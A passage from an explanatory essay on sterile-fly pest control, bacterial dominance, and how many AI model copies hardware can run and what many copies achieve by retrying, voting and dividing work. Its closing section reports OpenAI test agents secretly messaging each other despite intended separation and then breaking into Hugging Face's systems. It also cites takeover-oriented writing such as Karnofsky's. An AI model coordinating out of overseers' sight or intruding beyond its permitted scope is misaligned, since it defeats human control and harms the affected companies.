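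Timing mattered even more in Libya, which the fly had reached by 1988, probably with imported livestock. Van der Vloedt and Klassen report that Libya could have had 20 million fertile flies by midsummer 1991. Eradication takes at least ten sterile flies for each wild one, so it would have taken at least 200 million, but the factory in Mexico could supply only 40 to 100 million a week. Planners therefore flew the sterile flies in over the winter, when wild ones were scarce, and the outbreak ended within months.

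Bull and Gomulkiewicz (2022), in *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination*, modelled whether insects would evolve resistance to this method, as they did to DDT. Any female that could recognise and avoid sterile males would have far more offspring, but in the model such resistance usually evolved too slowly to save the population, provided people kept releasing sterile males at a constant rate. Flies bred in the factory also adapt to captivity, and Van der Vloedt and Klassen say that breeders therefore have to replace the strain about every 18 months with one that still performs well in the wild.

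The sterile insect technique doesn't suit every pest. Benedict (2021), in *Sterile Insect Technique*, notes that mosquitoes don't meet Knipling's conditions because they are so numerous and breed so fast. Willis and Burt (2025), in *Engineering drive–selection balance for localized population suppression with neutral dynamics*, call sterile males impractical for many species because they disappear after one generation, so people must keep releasing more.

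A campaign also works better when it covers everywhere the pest lives. *The Insect Pest Control Laboratory of the Joint FAO/IAEA Programme* describes another of Knipling's models, in which killing 99% of the insects in nine-tenths of an area each year leaves 100 times as many after five years as killing 90% of them everywhere, because insects in the untreated tenth keep breeding.

### The screwworm's return

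The Panama barrier held for about two decades. According to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026), cases surged in Panama in 2023 and the fly then spread through Central America and Mexico. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased animal movement, illegal livestock trading, environmental pressures, and gaps in surveillance and response, but does not list resistance to sterile males as a cause. By late June 2026, Mexico had reported more than 29,000 cases since November 2024, according to FOX 7 Austin's *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as Texas outbreak expands* (2026).

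Success against the screwworm had made it harder to respond when the fly returned. The United States had closed its own fly factories, leaving only the one in Panama, according to WTOP's *Screwworm fly detected in Texas decades after cattle threat was largely eradicated* (2026). On 3 June 2026 the USDA confirmed a case in a three-week-old calf in south Texas. The agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said there was no reason to believe the fly would become established.

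At that point, aircraft were releasing about 4 million sterile flies a week near the border, less than a tenth of what the Florida campaign had needed. KERA News' *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026) gives Rollins's targets as 30 million a week by the end of the summer and 100 million by the end of the year. A $750 million factory in Texas should produce as many as 300 million more a week, but not until autumn 2027. *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that politicians of both parties agreed production was far too low. Critics quoted in Vet Times' *USDA screwworm response blasted after Texas case confirmed* (2026) also blamed a slow response and cuts to federal agencies. The Trump administration had cut programmes that monitored and contained the fly in Central America.

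Screwworm detections fell sharply in August and September, then rose again. The total was 79 on 1 November (KEDT, *New World screwworm cases surge to 79*, 2026) and 191 by 29 November, across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. KEDT reports that 104 of those cases came in November, more than in all the earlier months together. This is still a tiny number compared with Florida's 1.3 million cases in the 1930s, and a cold winter could reduce the flies again. But the resurgence shows that people had never permanently defeated the screwworm north of Panama. They were holding it back with a steady supply of sterile flies and constant inspection, and it returned when these were no longer enough.

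### Do bacteria dominate the Earth?

In his 1996 book *Full House*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that bacteria, not humans, are and always have been the dominant form of life on Earth. They have existed for more than three billion years, live almost everywhere from hot springs to deep rock, and use a wider range of chemistry than all plants and animals. Other life depends on them, and no human weapon could destroy them. Gould also suspected that they outweigh all other life, but this now looks wrong, since Bar-On and colleagues estimate that plants have more than six times the mass of bacteria.

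Most of Gould's case holds up if dominance means abundance, endurance or importance to other life. It is much weaker if dominance means control. Bacteria have changed the size of the human population. The Black Death, a bacterial plague, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the 14th century. Bacteria also sustain people by helping them digest food and by turning nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. But no group of bacteria decided on any of this. Cells in a colony can coordinate through chemical signals, but bacteria as a whole have no common aim, and many kill one another for food and space.

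Humans control gorillas in a way that plague never controlled humans, because people can notice what they are doing and choose otherwise. Gould could have replied that humans have no common aim towards gorillas either, since farmers who clear a forest mostly want land and the gorillas lose their home as a side effect. But people have also set up reserves for gorillas and brought back the bison, whereas plague bacteria could not have chosen to spare a town. People could also learn how the disease spread, although that took another five centuries.

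## How many copies of an AI system can run

Bacteria become numerous by copying themselves quickly, and engineers can copy an AI model faster than a bacterium divides. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download, has a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and progress. A 10-gigabit connection, ordinary in a data centre, can move the file in about seven minutes. If every computer that has the file keeps sending it to new ones, one copy becomes 1,024 in about 70 minutes. The copying introduces no mutations, so every copy is as capable as the original.

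### Storing weights and running copies

Running a stored model requires electricity and AI chips with the model's weights loaded into memory, but many copies can share one loaded set of weights. A model writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. To produce each token, the chips read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and one reading can serve hundreds of copies, each working on its own text. Apart from the shared weights, each copy mainly needs its own cache, which stores the results of processing the text it has read so far. For Kimi K2.6, the cache for 8,500 tokens takes up less than 0.3 gigabytes.

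Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6. With fairly short texts, adding copies raised the rack's total output up to about 870 copies. By then the chips were calculating constantly, so any further copy would only slow the others down. With texts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reached this point at about 130 copies. The first copy on a rack is therefore very expensive, but the next hundred or more cost little. By contrast, each elephant added to a herd needs as much food as the ones already there.

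Once the chips are fully busy, a simple division gives the number of copies:

copies running = available compute ÷ compute per copy

Both quantities are in FLOP per second. The formula is simple, but estimates of its inputs differ by factors of a thousand.

### Karnofsky's estimate from 2022

Holden Karnofsky made a well-known early estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to know how many copies a developer could run with the compute it had just used to train the first AI system as capable as a person. His figures came from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated AI's compute needs partly from those of the human brain. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each running copy:

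10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 32 million seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of running time, enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. The number that could run at once depends on how quickly the developer trained the system. If training took four months, the same hardware could run nearly a billion copies at a time.

Karnofsky imagined a single system, arriving around 2036, that could do more or less anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training the system takes far more computation than running it, which is why the number of copies is so large. The calculation also assumes that the developer stops training and uses all its hardware for inference, and that the chips work as efficiently at inference as they did in training. It treats a copy running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as equal to one person, and it leaves out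 memory.

Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure would cut the result to 30 million copy-years if nothing else changed. But her central estimates also have human-level AI arriving later and needing more compute to train, and Karnofsky says that using them throughout would give an even larger number of copies.

### The estimate with 2026 figures

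The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰ FLOP. By his estimate of the compute each copy needs, that would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, as it has recently, training runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in just under five years.

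Current models need less compute to run than he assumed, though they can't do everything a remote worker can. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. A copy writing 35 tokens a second would then need 3.5 to 21 trillion FLOP per second, and the compute that trained Grok 4 could run between 750,000 and 4.5 million copies for a year. This figure leaves out the compute used for reading and combines one company's training run with another's model, so it is good only to the nearest factor of ten or so. *Counting AGIs* quotes a much lower estimate for an earlier model, about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel at 10 words a second.

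The world's total stock of chips gives a better upper limit than the chips used for one training run, because a developer can run copies on other chips too. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* counts the stock in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could in theory do as many operations per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 million of them could do 3.2 × 10²². Dividing by Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ gives 320 million copies, which matches his figure by coincidence. But chips doing inference usually reach only about 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, which would reduce the number to between 16 and 96 million.

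*Is a compute crunch coming?* gives a more realistic estimate of the computing power needed to run a copy, because its model was adjusted to fit 111 test runs on real hardware. It covers only the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, and requires that every user get at least 35 tokens a second. The table divides the paper's estimates of total output by 35 to give the largest number of copies that could run at once.

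| Case | Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Total tokens written per second | Copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |
| Middle | 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| High | 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |

The hardware and the model are the same in every row, so the fortyfold range comes entirely from how much text each copy has to read. The high case resembles a chatbot answering questions. The other two are closer to agents, copies that carry out multi-step tasks by using software and reading the results. An agent that can reuse its cache doesn't have to reprocess all its text, so the low case may be too low. If capacity kept growing 3.4 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the three cases would rise to about 50 million, 580 million and 1.9 billion copies by the end of 2026.

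Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model when Epoch AI did this work, but the best closed models may use more compute per token, and their developers don't publish the details. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started instead from the supply of fast memory expected from 2025 through 2027, and found that it could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million running at once. With cheap models, the upper limit is nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chipmakers still have to make much of this memory, so fewer agents could run on the best models today.

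The estimates based on the world's stock of chips or its supply of memory all exceed 10 million copies, and the higher ones are comparable to the number of workers in a large country. They assume that all the chips are used to run copies of one model, which nobody does. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 44% of its share for inference.

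### Better models or more copies

An ant colony with a fixed supply of food can raise a few strong workers or many weak ones, and a developer with a fixed supply of chips faces a similar choice. A model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses to process a token. If it uses P weights per token and handles s tokens a second, then ignoring the extra work that long texts require,

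compute per copy = 2 × P × s

Doubling P therefore halves the number of copies. Karnofsky accounted for this and expected developers to run fewer copies of a larger model only if those copies produced at least as much in total as more copies of a smaller model would.

A developer can also improve results without a larger model by letting it reason for longer before it answers. If a task takes L tokens, the number of tasks that the hardware can finish each second is

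compute ÷ (2 × P × L)

A model that needs ten times as many tokens to solve a problem finishes a tenth as many problems on the same chips. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that, for this reason, a developer might not suddenly be able to run a vast number of human-level copies. The first system to reach that level might do so only by reasoning at enormous length, and its developer could then run few copies of it. Karnofsky's assumption that training takes far more computing power than running the system would no longer hold.

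Falling costs make this limit temporary for any particular level of ability. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI report that the price of a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes one of the measures, the cost of answering a multiple-choice science question with a model that gets at least 81.25% of such questions right. If compute per task fell as fast as the price, hardware that could run one million copies could run 13 million equally able copies a year later.

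That is probably too generous. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips, and a test question is much shorter than a week of office work. Developers tend to spend some of the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. Still, Ord's argument is strongest for the first year or so after a new ability appears. After that, the number of copies with that ability is likely to rise quickly, even if the newest model can't run in greater numbers.

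The ant comparison is also limited because AI systems can trade size for numbers much faster. Evolution took millions of years to thin the workers' armour, and a colony can't turn one large worker into ten small ones when the task changes. A data centre can stop a large model and start many copies of a small one within minutes, or run both and give the hard problems to the large one.

### Running speed

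Speed is a third advantage, besides ability and number. Epoch AI assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. By that measure, a copy writing 35 tokens a second thinks about four times as fast as a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a future model that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, with millions of instances running on the hardware that trained it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts a million copies thinking 50 times as fast as people.

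A given set of chips can run fewer copies if each copy runs faster. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second could run about 11,400 copies at 35 tokens a second, or at best 1,140 copies at 350. The faster copies produce no more in total, but they are more useful when each step depends on the one before. A thousand people can't write a proof in a thousandth of the time if nobody can begin the second step until someone has finished the first. A single copy running at 50 times human speed could do a year of such thinking in about a week.

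However, thinking is only part of most jobs. Suppose a programmer spends ten hours on a task, eight thinking and two waiting for tests to run. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast needs under ten minutes for the thinking but still has to wait two hours, so it finishes less than five times as fast. Amodei also notes that slow responses from software and the physical world may limit a fast AI. The waiting would be much longer in biology or engineering, where an experiment can take weeks.

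### Limits on chips and power

Copying an AI system's weights takes minutes, but building the hardware to run twice as many copies takes most of a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in a year, which means it doubled in about nine months. The human population grew fastest in the 1960s, at a rate that would have doubled it in about 35 years.

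The capacity to run agents has grown faster than computing power. Chips running agents spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, and recent designs are much better at this. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all chips sold by mid-2026 with those sold a year earlier, using an index of how many agents' requests a chip can handle at once. According to the Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 chip scores eight times as high as the older H200. But in a test with a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput the index predicted. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the next generation should improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2 times.

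An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025. AI companies therefore can't get much more of either by outbidding other industries, so further growth has to come from new factories. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that the memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

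The shortage also limits a feedback loop that Karnofsky described, in which copies earn money to rent or buy hardware for more copies. Copies with plenty of money could still outbid other users for existing chips, and they might find ways to run more copies on the same chips. But they couldn't increase the supply of new chips faster than factories can be built and equipped.

Data centres are slow and expensive to build too. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. Electricity is also a limit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the electricity demand from all AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses.

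A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts. That is about 11 watts per copy in the high case above, compared with about 20 for a human brain, and more than 400 watts in the low case, several times what a whole human body uses at rest. Cooling and other equipment add to both figures. Electricity therefore doesn't stop copies from outnumbering people in principle, but a billion copies at 400 watts each would need 400 gigawatts, 40 times what AI chips used at the start of 2026.

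Demand for tokens has been growing around tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while supply has been growing 3.4-fold. If this continues, the price of using the best models will rise, and many users will switch to smaller ones. The number of copies could then grow quickly while the average copy becomes less capable than the best available model.

### Why an agent is not a worker

Counts of agents that companies run are much lower than these theoretical limits. In September 2026, Anthropic described roughly 30,000 agents on one of its internal platforms. That figure doesn't include the many more copies of its models that its customers run.

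Running 30,000 agents is not equivalent to having 30,000 extra employees, because an agent may run for five minutes or for days and may spend most of that time waiting for a program to finish. It may also fail at a task any employee could do, however many tokens it uses.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day around September 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to about 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, GPT-5 would equal 2.4 to 24 million people working eight hours a day.

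Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million AI workers, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and 300 million. A third method, dividing OpenAI's inference compute by the estimated processing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. The result depends more on how a worker is defined than on how many chips OpenAI has. All these figures apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could do.

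The METR figures show that the number of running copies is, by itself, a poor measure of how much work they can do. At 35 tokens a second, a copy would take between about 6 and 63 hours, depending on the task, to do what a programmer does in an eight-hour day. Since it can run 24 hours a day, it might replace nearly four programmers on one kind of task and less than half of one on another.

Counting tokens can be misleading too. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, agents were using about five times as many tokens as people by August 2026. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed and reread from a cache, according to Tom's Hardware. Extra copies also bring diminishing returns on hard problems, Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, so even a correct count of copies wouldn't show how much they could do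 together.

### Can copies pool what they learn?

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks digital copies have an advantage over people, however many copies there are and however clever each one is, because a model's weights work on any suitable hardware. The same model can therefore run in many places and outlast every machine it runs on. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* contrasts this with brains, in which knowledge depends on the particular connections of one individual. When that individual dies, the knowledge dies too, unless a student has learned it by imitation, which is slow and loses a lot.

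Identical copies can also combine what they learn without teaching each other. Suppose n copies start from the same weights W, and each trains on different data. The training changes the weights of the first copy by Δ₁, those of the second by Δ₂, and so on. Engineers can average the changes and give every copy the new weights

W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) ÷ n

Each copy then benefits from data that only the others were trained on. People can't do this, because no two brains have matching connections that could be averaged. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

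Averaging the copies' weights works well only if the copies started from the same weights. In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network different examples. Averaging a pair produced a better network than either when both had started from the same random weights, but a much worse one when they had started from different weights. Averaging also weakens what only a few copies have learned. If one copy in a thousand has learned something, its change shrinks to a thousandth in the average, and the other copies may learn almost nothing from it.

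Developers do train models this way. They put copies of the same model on many groups of chips, give each group different text, and average the resulting adjustments before the next step. This lets a model train on far more text than one machine could process in a reasonable time, which supports Hinton's explanation of why chatbots have so much knowledge.

After training, a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A copy that works out how to fix a company's database keeps the solution only in the text of that session, or in notes that later copies can read. Those notes are much closer to human writing than to averaged weights, and each copy that uses them has to process them again. Developers can train the next version on records of such sessions, which passes some of what was learned to every later copy, but only after weeks or months.

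Copies of an AI system could in principle share what they learn faster than they do now. Google's phone keyboard has for years improved its word suggestions by training small models on people's phones and averaging the changes. Doing the same for a model with a trillion weights while millions of copies are at work would take much more communication and memory, and something wrong learned by one copy could affect all the others. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems could pick up missing skills very quickly if millions of them learned on the job and shared the results. The large models that companies sell today still do most of their learning before the copies start work.

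## What many copies can achieve together

Copies of an AI model start work with the same knowledge, so a thousand of them don't know a thousand times as much as one. What they add depends on the kind of work. They can all attempt the same problem until one solves it, combine their answers into one judgement, or split up a large job.

### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a copy has a chance p of solving a problem, and therefore a chance 1 − p of failing. If k copies try independently, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one succeeds is

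1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each copy independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With a thousand copies, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The same calculation explains why a large infection so often contains a bacterium that resists a drug.

Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes extra copies less useful than the formula suggests. Suppose a copy has a 4% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance on the rest. Its average chance is still 2%, but a hundred copies would solve only about 49% of the set, and no number of copies could solve more than half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a milder version of this effect in tests of real models. On any single problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average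 across many problems fell much more slowly because the hardest problems needed far more attempts than the rest.

Repeated attempts can lift a weak model above a strong one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one. If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of fixing each bug, 20 attempts would have fixed about 97%, so many of the bugs must have been much too hard for it. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek fixed 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while a single attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% and cost $51.

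Newer models show the same effect. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a coding model with about 7 billion weights got eight attempts at each task, while a model with about 32 billion got only one. The small model essentially matched the large one on one set of tasks and beat it on three others, while running faster and using less energy.

Models cannot solve some problems however many times they try. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia family of models 10,000 attempts at each problem in a competitive programming set, and the models solved none.

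### Recognising the right answer

A correct answer is useful only if someone can pick it out from the wrong ones. In the experiments above, software tests did this. On mathematics problems without such a test, Brown and colleagues found that increasing attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 83% to 98%. But when they chose the final answer by a vote or with a model trained to score answers, the share answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

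*Blind Spots* (2026) measured the same gap on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A small model's attempts succeeded 42% of the time on average, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 85% of tasks. When the model had to choose the best of its 32 attempts, it chose a successful one on only 54% of tasks.

If the checker makes mistakes, extra copies can raise the success rate only up to a limit. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts at a problem with a 2% success rate, it accepts all 200 right answers and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right about 67% of the time, however many copies are trying. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general rule that success levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct.

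An imperfect checker limits the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach, and the limit is lowest on the hardest problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, it accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one, so only about 9% of accepted answers are right. According to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), more computing power can't separate the wrong accepted answers from the right ones. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs avoids this problem because it never accepts a wrong proof.

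An antibiotic reliably separates bacteria that have a working defence from those that don't, because it kills the ones without it. Copies of an AI model gain most in work where something outside the model sorts good attempts from bad just as reliably. That includes much of programming and mathematics, as well as breaking into computers, where an intruder can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. It includes much less of politics or business strategy, where results may take years to appear and people may still disagree about what caused them.

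### Pooling judgements

When a group can't test its answers, it can vote or average its estimates. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are each right more than half the time and make independent errors, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Copies of one model don't make independent errors. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. If σ² (sigma squared) measures how widely one copy's errors vary, the same measure for the average of n copies is

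(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula for votes. The average of m independent voices would have a spread of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voices that n copies are worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between the copies' judgments, r, is 0.3, a thousand copies are worth about three independent voices. As the number of copies grows, that figure approaches 1/r, so a million copies would do hardly any better.

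| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even these figures overstate the benefit when all the copies err in the same direction, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between copies. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this with small open models, using up to 30 copies of each. On questions requiring a rough numerical estimate, about 87% of the squared error was common to all the copies of a model, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the correct answer on 31.6% of questions, and the average of 30 copies did so on 33.4%.

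Voting has a similar weakness, since a large group of copies will settle on whichever answer the model gives most often, even if it is wrong. Suppose each copy gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various others the rest of the time. A vote among a thousand copies would choose that wrong answer about 96% of the time, compared with 45% for a single copy.

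In Henrich's model of human culture, larger populations do better because their best members are more skilled and others learn from them. Identical copies of an AI are all equally skilled, so running more of them doesn't add a rare genius for the others to learn from. One copy may still do better than the others on a particular attempt through luck.

### Do different models think differently?

Using models from several companies doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters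 with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

The "right" answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the errors may reflect a shared way of reading rather than mistakes. But questions with definite answers give much the same result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice legal questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

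*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, covered more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, better models will give less protection against one another's mistakes.

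Models also respond alike when a task has no single correct answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's were. Kohli cites another 2025 study, in which Jiang and colleagues called this sameness an "artificial hivemind".

Letting copies discuss a question often improves their answers, but mostly because each copy gets to think again. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that discussion raised five-copy teams' scores on school mathematics from 34% to 62%. The gain was nearly the same whether each copy could see the work of one other copy (26.5 percentage points) or 29 others (26.6). The researchers had asked the copies to answer before explaining, so much of the gain probably came from giving them a chance to reason.

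*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, examined this more closely. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies that debated gave no more variety of answers than one copy. Showing copies irrelevant text in place of other copies' answers often helped about as much as letting each one review its own work. Only mixing different model families raised the maximum number of independent voices. Most of the models were small, and larger ones might make better use of each other's arguments.

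### Dividing a job

Many jobs involve too much work for one copy to do quickly. A thousand copies can read a thousand documents in the time one copy takes to read one, so for this kind of work numbers count in full. But most large jobs include some steps that nobody can divide. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely these steps limit the benefit of adding more machines. If s is the share of a job that has to happen one step at a time and n copies divide the rest equally, the job finishes faster by a factor of

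1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

If a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 5 hours of that work can't be divided among copies, ten copies can finish it in 14.5 hours. A thousand copies can finish it in 5.1 hours, about as long as a single copy running 20 times as fast would take. No number of copies can finish it in less than 5 hours.

Amdahl's law leaves out the effort of organising the team. If one coordinator has to spend a minute on each copy, coordinating a thousand copies adds nearly 17 hours, and the job takes almost 22 hours. Six copies would finish it in 21 hours. The fastest team would have about 75 copies and take 7.5 hours. A coordinator could delegate to other coordinators, as managers do in a large company, but each layer adds delays and chances of misunderstanding.

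### Single agents against teams

To measure what teamwork adds, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same resources. Otherwise the team might win just because it used more computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest such comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, giving teams and single agents the same tools and an equal total budget. The four kinds of team ranged from agents that worked separately to agents that took orders from a coordinator. The table shows the change relative to a single agent's success rate, so a rise from 30% to 45% would count as a 50% gain.

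| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 57% to 81% better |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% worse to 9% better |
| Everyday office tasks | 63% | 11% worse to 6% better |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | 2% better with separate agents, 19% worse with a coordinator |
| Fixing software | 52% | 2% to 15% worse |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | 39% to 70% worse |

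The average across all the teams was a loss of 0.3%, but the differences between tasks matter more. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The *Minecraft* tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent, and it used up its budget on messages.

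No team in the study had more than four agents, so the results can't show what a thousand would do. Kim, Gu and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it does better. The idea is reasonable, since a team has less to add when one agent rarely fails, but the evidence for the exact figure is weak. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the effect behind the rule disappears under a stricter statistical test, and that the trials used to check it on software and command-line work had only 20 tasks each.

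Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. Each team had one agent to talk to the customer, one to look up and change records, and one to advise on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 percentage points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

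Part of the loss came from the team's design. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the tools, and the agent that had to use them exactly followed only about a quarter of the orders to change records. A better-designed team would probably have lost by less. The failure also shows that when several agents divide a job, they can easily lose knowledge that a single agent would have had, even if they are copies of the same model.

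Teams can improve strong systems when cost matters less. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a multi-agent system called Sol Ultra scored 91.9% on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 88.8% for the single-agent setting. The 3.1-point gain means about 28% fewer failures. This result goes against the 45% rule, although the two settings may not have used equal computing power.

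### When 1,200 agents organised themselves

In all of these experiments, researchers decided how the agents would work together. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised themselves without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had started tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Some found a way to leave messages for each other, and a large group then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

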